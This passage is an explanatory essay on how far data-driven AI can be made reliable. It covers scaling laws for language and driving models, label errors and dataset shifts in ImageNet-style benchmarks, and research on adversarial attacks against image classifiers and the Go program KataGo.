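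Linear regression is much simpler than a deep network, and the tail in their model consists of faint patterns in the data, not rare events. But it is still a clear case where ordinary training with noisy labels avoids the penalty. Shrinking the steps is also standard practice, because it lets the random pushes average out. So Mobileye's result is a plausible account of how one training procedure can go wrong, but it is far from showing a limit on learning from data. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the result, since it is developing its own alternative to collecting more data.

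### The Chinchilla exponents

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their theory with figures from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They say that under the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind published in 2022, error falls as the amount of data grows, with an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times the data.

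The published exponents are much larger. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis that put the two exponents at 0.35 and 0.37. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported values below 0.1, including about 0.095 for data.

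Much of the difference comes from the 1.69, an estimate of the irreducible error, which exists because nobody can predict every next word. Hoffmann and colleagues separated it out, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law that falls all the way to zero. For a very large model, the term with N is negligible, and raising the data from 10 billion tokens to 100 billion cuts the part of the loss that data can remove from 0.65 to 0.34, which is an exponent of 0.28. The total loss falls only from 2.34 to 2.03, and a power law fitted to those totals would have an exponent of about 0.06. The same model can therefore seem to learn quickly or very slowly, depending on whether the irreducible error is subtracted first.

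Another difference, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that Kaplan and colleagues based their advice about model size on unfinished training runs.

Two analyses of the same experiments give exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. With the first, a tenfold cut in the removable loss takes about 3,700 times the data. With the second, it takes about 500 times. These estimates differ sevenfold, though both are far below ten billion. Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the gap widened.

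The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to whatever came next, so none of these numbers is a crash rate. Suppose a driving model gives a 50% chance each to overtaking a cyclist and waiting behind her, and human drivers do split evenly. Its loss is about 0.69 whichever happens, although both choices may be safe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate what it would take to lower the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, but the total loss can't get near those values while drivers' choices vary. Only the excess above the floor set by that variation can, and that excess is the part with the larger exponents.

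A model can also have a very low average loss and still fail every time in some rare situation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make this point with the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. If such scenes have probability p, a system that hits the motorcyclist every time adds only an amount proportional to p to its average loss. This is a better argument for concentrating on rare cases than the one from the Chinchilla exponents.

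### Scaling laws measured on driving

Researchers at two companies have fitted scaling laws to driving. They measured some results in open loop, by comparing the path a model predicts with the path a person drove. They measured others in closed loop, where the model drives in a simulator and its mistakes change what happens next.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models take as input the lanes, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of road users, rather than camera images. They predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. As computation grew, the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The researchers couldn't say whether the constant was irreducible or came from the limited data, the overlap between training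 examples or details missing from the input.

For a given amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the computation went into processing data. The researchers suggest that driving models need the extra data to learn the less common kinds of driving, because recordings are mostly uneventful, such as going straight. This explanation fits the long-tail theory, but they didn't test it.

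Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks at NVIDIA to predict a car's path directly from camera images. They increased the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours and measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds. As the data grew, the error fell towards a floor, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.4. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000.

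The 5% improvement takes so much data because, by the fitted formula, about 93% of the error at 8,192 hours is a floor that more data can't reduce. The exponent of 0.4 isn't low, and without the floor, each tenfold cut in error would take about 300 times the data. But the floor is specific to one small network and isn't a limit on driving in general. When Naumann and colleagues used a larger network, it matched the small network's 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours, 63% less data.

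Their forecasts were also too optimistic. A curve fitted to the runs up to 2,048 hours implied that about 4,800 hours would reach an error rate that actually took 8,192.

The two studies disagree about closed-loop driving. At Waymo, the number of failures in 30-second simulated scenes fell steadily as computation grew, but Baniodeh and colleagues warn that a range of a few hundredfold in computation is too short to establish a power law. They count a scene as failed if the policy causes a collision or gets much further or much less far along the route than the human driver did. The curve therefore combines collisions with failures such as hesitation, and the two may not fall at the same rate.

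In NVIDIA's experiments, closed-loop driving improved only up to 256 hours of data. With more data, the policy still left the road after about a kilometre on simulated highways with little traffic, even though its open-loop error kept falling. Making the training images look more like the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to distribution shift. Small steering errors take the car to positions that don't appear in the recordings of human drivers, so the policy has never learned to recover from them.

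Waymo's result is more encouraging, but its models started from a scene that a perception system had already interpreted. NVIDIA's models also had to interpret simulated images, and their design was deliberately simple. Both studies stop far short of the reliability that matters. We can learn little about the fifth or sixth nine of reliability from a policy that drives off the road after a kilometre, or from a count of failed scenes that includes driving too timidly.

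### Ways round the law

A scaling law holds for one way of training, so engineers can try to change the exponent instead of collecting more data, for example by selecting the training examples. If most new recordings resemble ones the network already handles well, it makes sense to discard those and keep the unusual ones.

In the long-tail model, suppose a perfect selector gives the memoriser one example of each situation, starting with the most common. This removes repeats but doesn't reduce the number of different situations. After n examples, the error is the total probability of the ranks beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−(b−1)). For b = 2, selection raises the exponent's magnitude from 0.5 to 1, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many examples instead of a hundred times as many. For b = 1.25, the magnitude rises only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the same cut still requires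 10,000 times as many examples.

*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed that a learner that generalises can do much better. In their theoretical model, each well-chosen example removes a constant share of what the learner still doesn't know. The error then falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each further nine takes the same number of additional examples, as in Karpathy's march. Their image recognition experiments, including some on ImageNet, beat the ordinary power law, but most of their methods for ranking examples worked poorly on a dataset as large as ImageNet. The selector also needs an ever larger pool of recordings to choose from.

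For driving, Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who trained on 30,000 hours of recordings and found significant gains from including more long-tail scenarios. Selecting rare cases from a fleet's recordings reduces labelling and training, but a car still has to encounter each case before anyone can select it, so the miles driven follow the slower law.

A company can get more out of those miles by also training on the behavior of other drivers its cars observe. When the Waymo researchers trained models only on the paths of other road users, ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere may be worth less. Engineers can also train on the same recordings several times. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, extra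 passes help as much as fresh data up to a limit that grows with the dataset.

Simulation can supply cases that no car has encountered. In an afternoon, an engineer can place a thousand overturned trucks on virtual roads, in rain, at night and around bends. Engineers then don't have to wait for a rare event to happen, but someone still has to think of it and simulate it accurately.

In pretraining, a network first learns from a large general collection of pictures, video or text. Unlike selection, this may let it treat many rare situations as versions of something familiar. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a modern network might understand, without special training, a person waving traffic down the road. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much of this ability comes without special training, and that today's models still have many gaps. Baniodeh and colleagues cite work from 2021 that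 found predictable benefits from pretraining as models and data grow, but average benefits don't show that the rarest cases improve. If pretraining does help more with rarer cases, it would change the exponent, and forecasts from older scaling laws would be too pessimistic.

Mobileye's own proposal is scenario boosting, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe in *Driving The Long Tail*. It builds on boosting, a method from the 1990s that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Boosting copes badly with mislabelled examples, because the model can never get them right and they attract more and more weight. Scenario boosting therefore works with types of scene, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

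min over θ of max over s of [average loss on examples of scenario s]

Taking the maximum selects the type of scene where the network does worst, and averaging within that type limits the effect of any single odd frame.

Meteor, a program built around a model that handles both images and language, searches for those scenes. In one example, it analyzes a pedestrian detector's failures and generates the hypothesis that the detector depends on seeing a head, a torso and legs. It then searches Mobileye's recordings with phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood". If the detector does clearly worse than average on the results, Meteor adds them to the training data. When there are too few real examples, it generates video.

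If the noise argument is right, the number of training steps needed is proportional to 1/p², so showing a rare case 100 times as often would cut the training needed for it 10,000-fold. However, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no measured results, so there is no evidence yet that Meteor improves the exponent, or even that it beats ordinary mining of rare cases. The search also starts from failures on scenes already in the training set, so Meteor has no failure to start from if no Mobileye car has recorded anything like the next strange scene.

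## How much of the remaining error in image recognition comes from the method?

The error curve in NVIDIA's driving experiments flattened towards a floor, but the curve doesn't show whether the cause was the network, the recordings or the test. These causes are easier to separate in image recognition, because researchers have checked, one at a time, the remaining answers counted as mistakes for a leading network, and found that nearly half weren't mistakes.

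### ImageNet from 2012 to 2022

The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs, each with one official label out of a thousand. Top-1 accuracy, now the usual measure, allows one guess per photograph, while the yearly ImageNet contest allowed five. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% for AlexNet, which won the contest in 2012. ResNet-152, a much deeper network from a few years later, reached 78.3%, and the best network of 2018 reached 82.9%. By 2022 the leading networks had similar scores. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) lists four of them at 90.5%, 90.7%, 90.9% and 91.0%.

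The error had fallen from 43.5% to 9% in ten years, but accuracy was still barely above 90%, and the latest gains were tenths of a point. Someone who saw only these scores could reasonably have concluded that deep learning was approaching its limit at labelling photographs.

### Wrong labels in the test

That conclusion assumes the official labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this for ImageNet and nine other collections. Reviewing every picture by hand would have cost too much, so they used a trained network, ResNet-50, to find suspects. For each picture they computed

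probability of the official label − highest probability of any other label

and flagged the 5,440 pictures with the lowest results. Five online workers then looked at each flagged picture beside examples of the official label and of the network's preferred one. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. By this rule 2,916 labels were wrong, or 5.83% of the test. For 1,428 of those pictures most workers chose the network's label instead. For the rest they accepted both labels, rejected both or reached no majority.

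Experts then examined a sample that included unflagged pictures, spending 67 seconds on each compared with the workers' five. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged ones, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of all the labels are faulty. If we weight the experts' figures by the sizes of the two groups, about half of the faulty labels belong to pictures that show two things from the list, such as a desk with a computer mouse on it. The experts clearly preferred the other label for only about 5% of all pictures.

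By these figures, a program that recognised everything perfectly, and guessed whenever two labels were right, would match the official label only about 86% of the time. Real networks reach 91%, presumably because they have also learned the labellers' habits, such as which of two objects in a scene usually gets the label.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this. They ranked 34 networks on pictures whose labels had a clear correction. NASNet, one of the best networks of 2018, came first by the official labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the smaller, older ResNet-18 went from last to first. However, they had used ResNet-50's predictions to find these pictures, and they included a picture only if the workers agreed with the label ResNet-50 predicted. This selection favours ResNet-50 and probably its close relative ResNet-18, so the reversal exaggerates the effect. Across the full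 test set, removing the bad labels hardly changed the ranking.

### One network's 676 mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues studied the mistakes that remain when a network gets credit for any acceptable label. They tested ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures for which earlier reviewers had listed every acceptable label. It still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers reviewed all of them, looking up unfamiliar categories and debating the cases where they disagreed. In one case, the network had labeled a yellow car with no taxi sign as a "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found photographs of the city's taxis and ruled that the network was right.

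In the end, 378 answers still counted as mistakes. The panel classed 155 of them as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. The network's error rate therefore varies greatly with what counts as an error.

| What counts as an error | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer other than the one official label | 10.5% | 1.0 |
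| Any answer that earlier reviewers had not accepted | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| Any answer that the panel also rejected | 2.1% | 1.7 |
| Only answers that the panel found obviously wrong | about 0.9% | 2.1 |

The comparison is approximate because the first row comes from the full test and the others from the reviewed part. Roughly a fifth of the apparent error was real, and less than a tenth consisted of blunders that would worry a user, so the apparent ceiling near 91% was mostly due to the test.

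The review could only lower the error rate, though, because the panel looked only at pictures that the network had supposedly got wrong. It never looked at those where the network agreed with a wrong official label, so some real mistakes must still count as successes.

ImageNet's official labels can be arbitrary. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the test photographs also appear in the training set, each with a different label there. ViT-3B matched the official test label on only 42.5% of these photographs, but 93.4% of its answers were acceptable when any correct label counted.

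Most of the 378 real mistakes were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The most frequently confused pairs of categories came up five times each, and most pairs only once or twice, so adding training pictures for a few difficult categories would fix very little. Again, the errors form a long tail, this time of unusual individual photographs. In one, the network mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, though a person would recognise it without ever having seen a hammer in that position. The ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

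On a subset of 1,000 pictures, ViT-3B scored 97.8% by the corrected labels, and a later system called Greedy Soups scored 98.6%. The best of the trained people earlier researchers tested scored 97.4%, with most of the errors on animals and plants. On objects, that person scored 99.0% and Greedy Soups 98.8%, a difference of at most two pictures.

Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong networks had made a major mistake. A fifth network, CoCa, got 42 of them right after training on ImageNet, while most networks from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25. CoCa's score is encouraging, but the researchers chose the pictures because particular networks failed on them, so any other network was likely to do somewhat better. They found no statistical evidence that stronger networks get rid of the worst mistakes first.

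### Estimating irreducible error from disagreement

Some of the remaining error may be irreducible, and there is a direct way to estimate how much. With only two possible answers, the formula for the lowest achievable error reduces to the average over all pictures of

min(c, 1 − c)

where c is the probability that the first answer is right, given the picture. Nobody knows c. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed asking many people about each picture and using the share who give the first answer. If 45 out of 50 people say "animal" and five say "vehicle", the picture adds 0.1 to the sum. The method needs no network, and not even the pictures, only the votes.

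They tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels on each side. Other researchers had already gathered about 50 votes for each test picture. They turned the ten categories into two-way questions in four ways. In all four, a network called the Vision Transformer made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set. It did make more errors on a fresh set of pictures, but still fewer than the estimated minimum. They then found a better explanation in how the pictures were labelled. The makers of CIFAR-10 had searched the internet for pictures of frogs, for example, and shrunk them afterwards, so the labels were based on full-sized photographs. The 50 voters saw only the shrunken versions and were often unsure, and the formula counted their doubt as irreducible error. When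 the researchers scored the network against the voters' answers, its error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

The network worked from the same shrunken pictures as the voters, and on one version of the question it was wrong only 0.05% of the time. The pixels must therefore have contained the answer even where people could not find it. Disagreement between people reflects the limits of human eyesight and knowledge as well as those of the picture. Fifty people can also all agree on a wrong answer.

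*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) offers a correction that assumes the votes at least rank the pictures correctly, from least to most likely to be an animal. The procedure sorts the pictures in that order and fits probabilities that never decrease along it and are as close as possible to the official labels. It then applies the formula to those probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this gave a far more plausible minimum error.

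The correction works only for two-way questions, and it can't measure very small errors. Ushio and colleagues prove that with 50 votes per picture, and voters whose doubts match the true probabilities, the original estimate is too low by at most 0.28 percentage points on average. The earlier guarantee allowed an error of more than 50 points, but even 0.28 points is over five times the network's entire error rate of 0.05%. Votes are therefore precise enough to show whether a task has an error floor near 10% or 1%, but not yet to show whether the floor in perception for driving is 0.01% or 0.0001%.

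### A second ImageNet

Wrong labels made networks look less accurate than they were, but a test can also make them look more accurate than they are. Researchers had tuned their networks against the same 50,000 photographs for years, and those photographs might have been unusually easy.

Recht and colleagues therefore built a new test of 10,000 pictures. They took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and gave the same instructions to workers on the same platform. Every network did worse, by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which cancelled about five years of progress. The order of the networks hardly changed, however, and a straight line described the drop well:

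new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. If networks had merely adapted to the old test, the later ones should have gained little on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test brought 1.11 points on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder and that networks were surprisingly sensitive to the difference.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way Recht and colleagues had matched the two tests. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers whether each candidate picture showed the labelled object, then picked new pictures with the same rates of agreement as the old ones. But with so few workers, the measurement was noisy. A mediocre picture could get eight votes out of ten by luck, and the new pool contained many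 mediocre pictures, while ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs.

Engstrom and colleagues worked out a simplified version. If n workers judge each picture, the new test is a mixture in which a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the pictures has the intended quality and the rest are no better than the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe how quality varies within the pool. With n = 10 and α = β = 2, only 71% of the pictures are as good as intended. Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture, and found average agreement of 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

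Careful researchers built the new test to expose a weakness in the networks, but about two thirds of the apparent weakness came from the test itself. The remaining third has probably shrunk since. CoCa, which Google trained in 2022 on billions of labelled and captioned pictures, scored 86.3% on the old test without any training on ImageNet itself. It scored 80.7% on the new test, compared with the 75.6% predicted by the line above.

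### Chairs lying on their sides

A rebuilt ImageNet still consists of photographs that people chose to put online, usually with the object upright and in its normal place. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. An app told each person which object to find, which of four rooms to put it in, how to turn it and which of three angles to photograph it from. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, including chairs on their backs and teapots in bathrooms. Barbu and colleagues released no matching training set and forbade anyone to train on the pictures.

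"ObjectNet" tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that its dataset shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better than the older ones, but the gap stayed large.

François Chollet, the designer of the ARC tests, had predicted this kind of failure two years earlier in *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras Blog. He argued that a deep network learns a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs and is reliable only on inputs close to its training examples, which he called local generalisation. He wrote that more layers and more data could "only superficially palliate" some of the resulting problems.

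Some of the ObjectNet gap again came from the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes Barbu and colleagues for giving whole scenes, often containing several objects, to networks that can name only one. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), cutting out the object first improves performance by 20–30%. That still leaves a substantial drop. It was also unclear how well people would do, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) called for human performance to be measured, since a few of the views are hard for people too.

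Larger networks then closed most of the gap. CoCa scored 82.7% on ObjectNet, within four points of its ImageNet result, again without training on either. Experiments in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) suggest that the best networks, unlike weaker ones, do not need the background to recognise an object. Replacing the background with plain grey made most networks less accurate but made the strongest more accurate. Rotating the background while the object stayed upright had no effect on the strongest networks.

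Orientation remained a problem. *Objaverse* (2022) tested CLIP models, which are networks trained on pictures with captions, on a large set of digital objects, each rendered from twelve random directions. The models scored far lower on a single random view than when they got credit for recognizing the object in any of the twelve. Part of that gap would appear even if their errors were unrelated to orientation, because twelve attempts give more chances to be right than one. The result fits Chollet's account but doesn't show how large the weakness is.

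CoCa's results don't refute Chollet either. A training set of billions of pictures contains many more overturned chairs than ImageNet's 1.2 million. CoCa may generalise better than older networks, or its training data may simply include the kinds of pictures on which they failed. The distinction hardly matters for labelling household photographs, but it matters where a system must be extremely reliable, because that depends on how it handles rare scenes.

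### Simple visual tasks in 2025 and 2026

The newest systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. They name objects very well, so researchers now test them on other visual skills.

*ZeroBench*, published in February 2025, contains 100 difficult questions about pictures, chosen to defeat the models of the day. None of the twenty models first tested answered any of them correctly, but the way the questions were chosen made a score of zero close to guaranteed. The result shows that such questions exist but doesn't show how common they are.

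*BabyVision*, from January 2026, is more informative because it includes a human baseline. Its 388 tasks need very little language or knowledge. They include spotting small differences, following one line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks. Adults scored 94.1% on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below a group of six-year-olds. It could identify hundreds of dog breeds but could not reliably follow a line. Stronger models have come out since, and the best score may well have risen.

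Whether larger models will fix this depends on the cause. One plausible explanation is that these models convert the picture into a form suited to language before they reason about it. That step would easily preserve "a red bicycle against a wall" but lose the exact course of a tangled line. If the detail is lost there, longer reasoning can't recover it, and the models need a different design, such as one that lets them mark up the picture or look again at part of it. If the detail survives and the models just lack training on such tasks, more data of the right kind will be enough.

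Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) draw the same distinction in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* for the networks driverless cars use to see. They separate weaknesses of nurture, such as biased data and poor labels, from weaknesses of nature, which are built into the method and harder to remove. Sensitivity to adversarial examples, images altered on purpose to fool a network, may belong to the second group. Researchers cannot tell a weakness of nurture from one of nature until someone supplies the missing data.

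### Does each gap close, or does another one open?

An optimist can point out that every carefully measured gap has turned out smaller than it looked, as on the rebuilt ImageNet, or has since narrowed, as on ObjectNet. A sceptic can answer that each time networks passed a test, researchers found something else that children do easily and networks could not, and that this should have stopped happening by now if the method had no basic weakness in vision.

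The record of models failing new tests and later closing the gap isn't strong evidence about the method's limits either way. People who look for failures will find them as long as the error is above zero, so we should expect new tests with terrible scores whether or not the method is about to stall. A closed gap also proves little, because developers can use a published test to decide what data to collect.

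A more useful question is how unusual a picture has to be before a network fails. In 2012, networks labelling objects often failed on ordinary photographs. In 2019 it took a chair on its side, and by 2022 many of the obvious mistakes involved cases as odd as the upright hammer. This looks like steady progress on increasingly rare cases, with no visible ceiling up to about 99% accuracy. But at the start of 2026, ordinary cases could still make networks fail at following lines and judging how things are arranged in space. A car or a robot hand depends on those skills at least as much as on naming objects.

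## Can a system that beats people on average still have gross weaknesses?

A test score in image recognition is an average, and a good average can hide failures that would make a system unfit to drive. The best networks correctly read about 99.9% of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the test set of MNIST, an old and easy collection. That test can't measure much higher reliability, because a handful of the digits are ambiguous. Even a perfect score on 10,000 pictures is compatible with an error rate of about 3 in 10,000. On American roads, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal.

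This comparison exaggerates the gap. The figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess, and the calculation counts only fatal errors, while the digit test counts every error. Drivers misjudge gaps in traffic and miss signs far more often than they kill anyone. But driving still requires more reliability than ordinary benchmarks are large enough to measure.

Ten nines is also still an average, because it covers all drivers and roads. Worst-case performance is a different quantity. If situation x occurs with probability p(x), and the system fails in it with probability e(x), then

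average failure rate = sum over x of p(x) × e(x)

worst-case failure rate = max over x of e(x)

Suppose a red car makes a mistake at one junction in a million, at random. A blue car fails every time at one kind of junction, which makes up one in a million. Both cars are right 99.9999% of the time on average, but the blue car's worst-case failure rate is 100%. Its average would also fall sharply if a town built fifty junctions of that kind, or if someone found these junctions and kept sending the car there.

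### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers look for a network's worst case using adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or altered to make it fail. The attacker usually starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly and changes each pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the standard limit on each change is 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%.

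Training changes the weights to lower the error E. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise it:

new x = old x + α × sign(∂E/∂x)

Here x is the brightness of one pixel and α is the size of the step. The sign is +1 if brightening the pixel raises the error and −1 if it lowers it. The attacker repeats this several times, and if a pixel's brightness has changed by more than 8 levels, resets the change to 8.

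A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Its score is a weighted sum of n input numbers. If every weight has size m and an attacker moves each number by ε in the more damaging direction, each change shifts the score by εm the same way, for a total of εmn. Random noise of the same strength pushes the score up as often as down, so its total effect is typically only εm√n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the attack moves the score about 55 times as far as noise does.

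Deep networks often behave much like linear classifiers when the input changes only slightly. They also learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people don't notice. An attacker can reverse the faint patterns without changing what a person sees.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, the field's standard set of four attacks, cuts accuracy to below 10% for nearly all networks that lack special protection. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack changes pictures enough to make the tampering easy to detect.

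### Where robustness levels off

The most widely studied protection is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks each picture before the network learns from it. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of average over pictures of [max over allowed changes of loss]

With ten attack steps per picture, training costs about nine times as much as usual.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks this way on up to 500 million pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, most of which came from image generators. Their best network labelled 93.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones, nearly three points above the previous record. They also fitted a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law, where N is the number of weights and D the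 number of training pictures:

loss = 0.48 + 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23

This version assumes that the generated pictures are as good as real ones. Another fit converts the loss into accuracy on attacked pictures:

accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

With unlimited weights and pictures, only the 0.48 remains, and accuracy levels off at about 90%. For pictures of the quality the generators produced, that figure rises to 0.56, and accuracy levels off at about 84%.

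Progress towards the plateau is also very slow. Given the exponents, cutting the removable part of the loss tenfold takes about 300 million times as much computation, even if N and D grow in the best proportion. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the day.

The slow progress is a practical limit, but much of the plateau seems to come from the test. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Some attacks had changed the picture so much that people also saw a different animal. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer matched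 their labels. Error on those is irreducible, because the attack has removed the information needed to recover the label.

The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because one comes from three people and the other from a very long extrapolation. Excluding the spoiled pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points and those pictures don't explain why the network does worse. The comparison still favours people, because the attack targeted only the network.

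The best result has improved little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 protected networks from RobustBench, the standard catalogue. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked pictures. The catalogue's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so newer work may be missing.

Protecting a network against attack also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The most robust network gets 93.6% of them right and the best unprotected network gets 99.5%, so the protected one makes about 13 times as many errors when nobody is attacking it. Some of the difference comes from the networks' designs. Across the CIFAR-10 networks that defend against this kind of attack, Bunzel found an average gap of 12 percentage points from the best unprotected network, but 7.6 points from unprotected networks of the same or a similar design. Even so, a car company that expected few attacks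 could make its cars less safe by protecting them this way.

More training data helped a lot with recognising chairs lying on their sides, but it has helped less with altered pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Robustness grew only logarithmically with the amount of data, and even the best models failed on altered pictures that people recognised effortlessly.

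### Beating KataGo

Go programs ought to be easier to defend against attack than image recognition systems. The best ones play far better than any person, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program that learns by playing itself has already trained against an opponent that is trying to win.

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions.

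The attacker first learned to exploit the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained the attacker again.

The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

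The attacker is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat. It beats KataGo by getting the program to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the stones. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

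A plausible explanation is that such rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so it had too few examples to learn how to handle them. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

### Three defences and their new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would hold against attackers trained against the defended program.

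One of the other two defences alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. The transformer program played at about the level of the top human players.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
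|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, with positions from newer attacks added (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same experiments. The rise from 27% to 56% doesn't show that the later network was weaker, because the researchers had trained a different attacker by then. They also found a flaw in the December 2023 network that didn't involve rings. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and the attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits.

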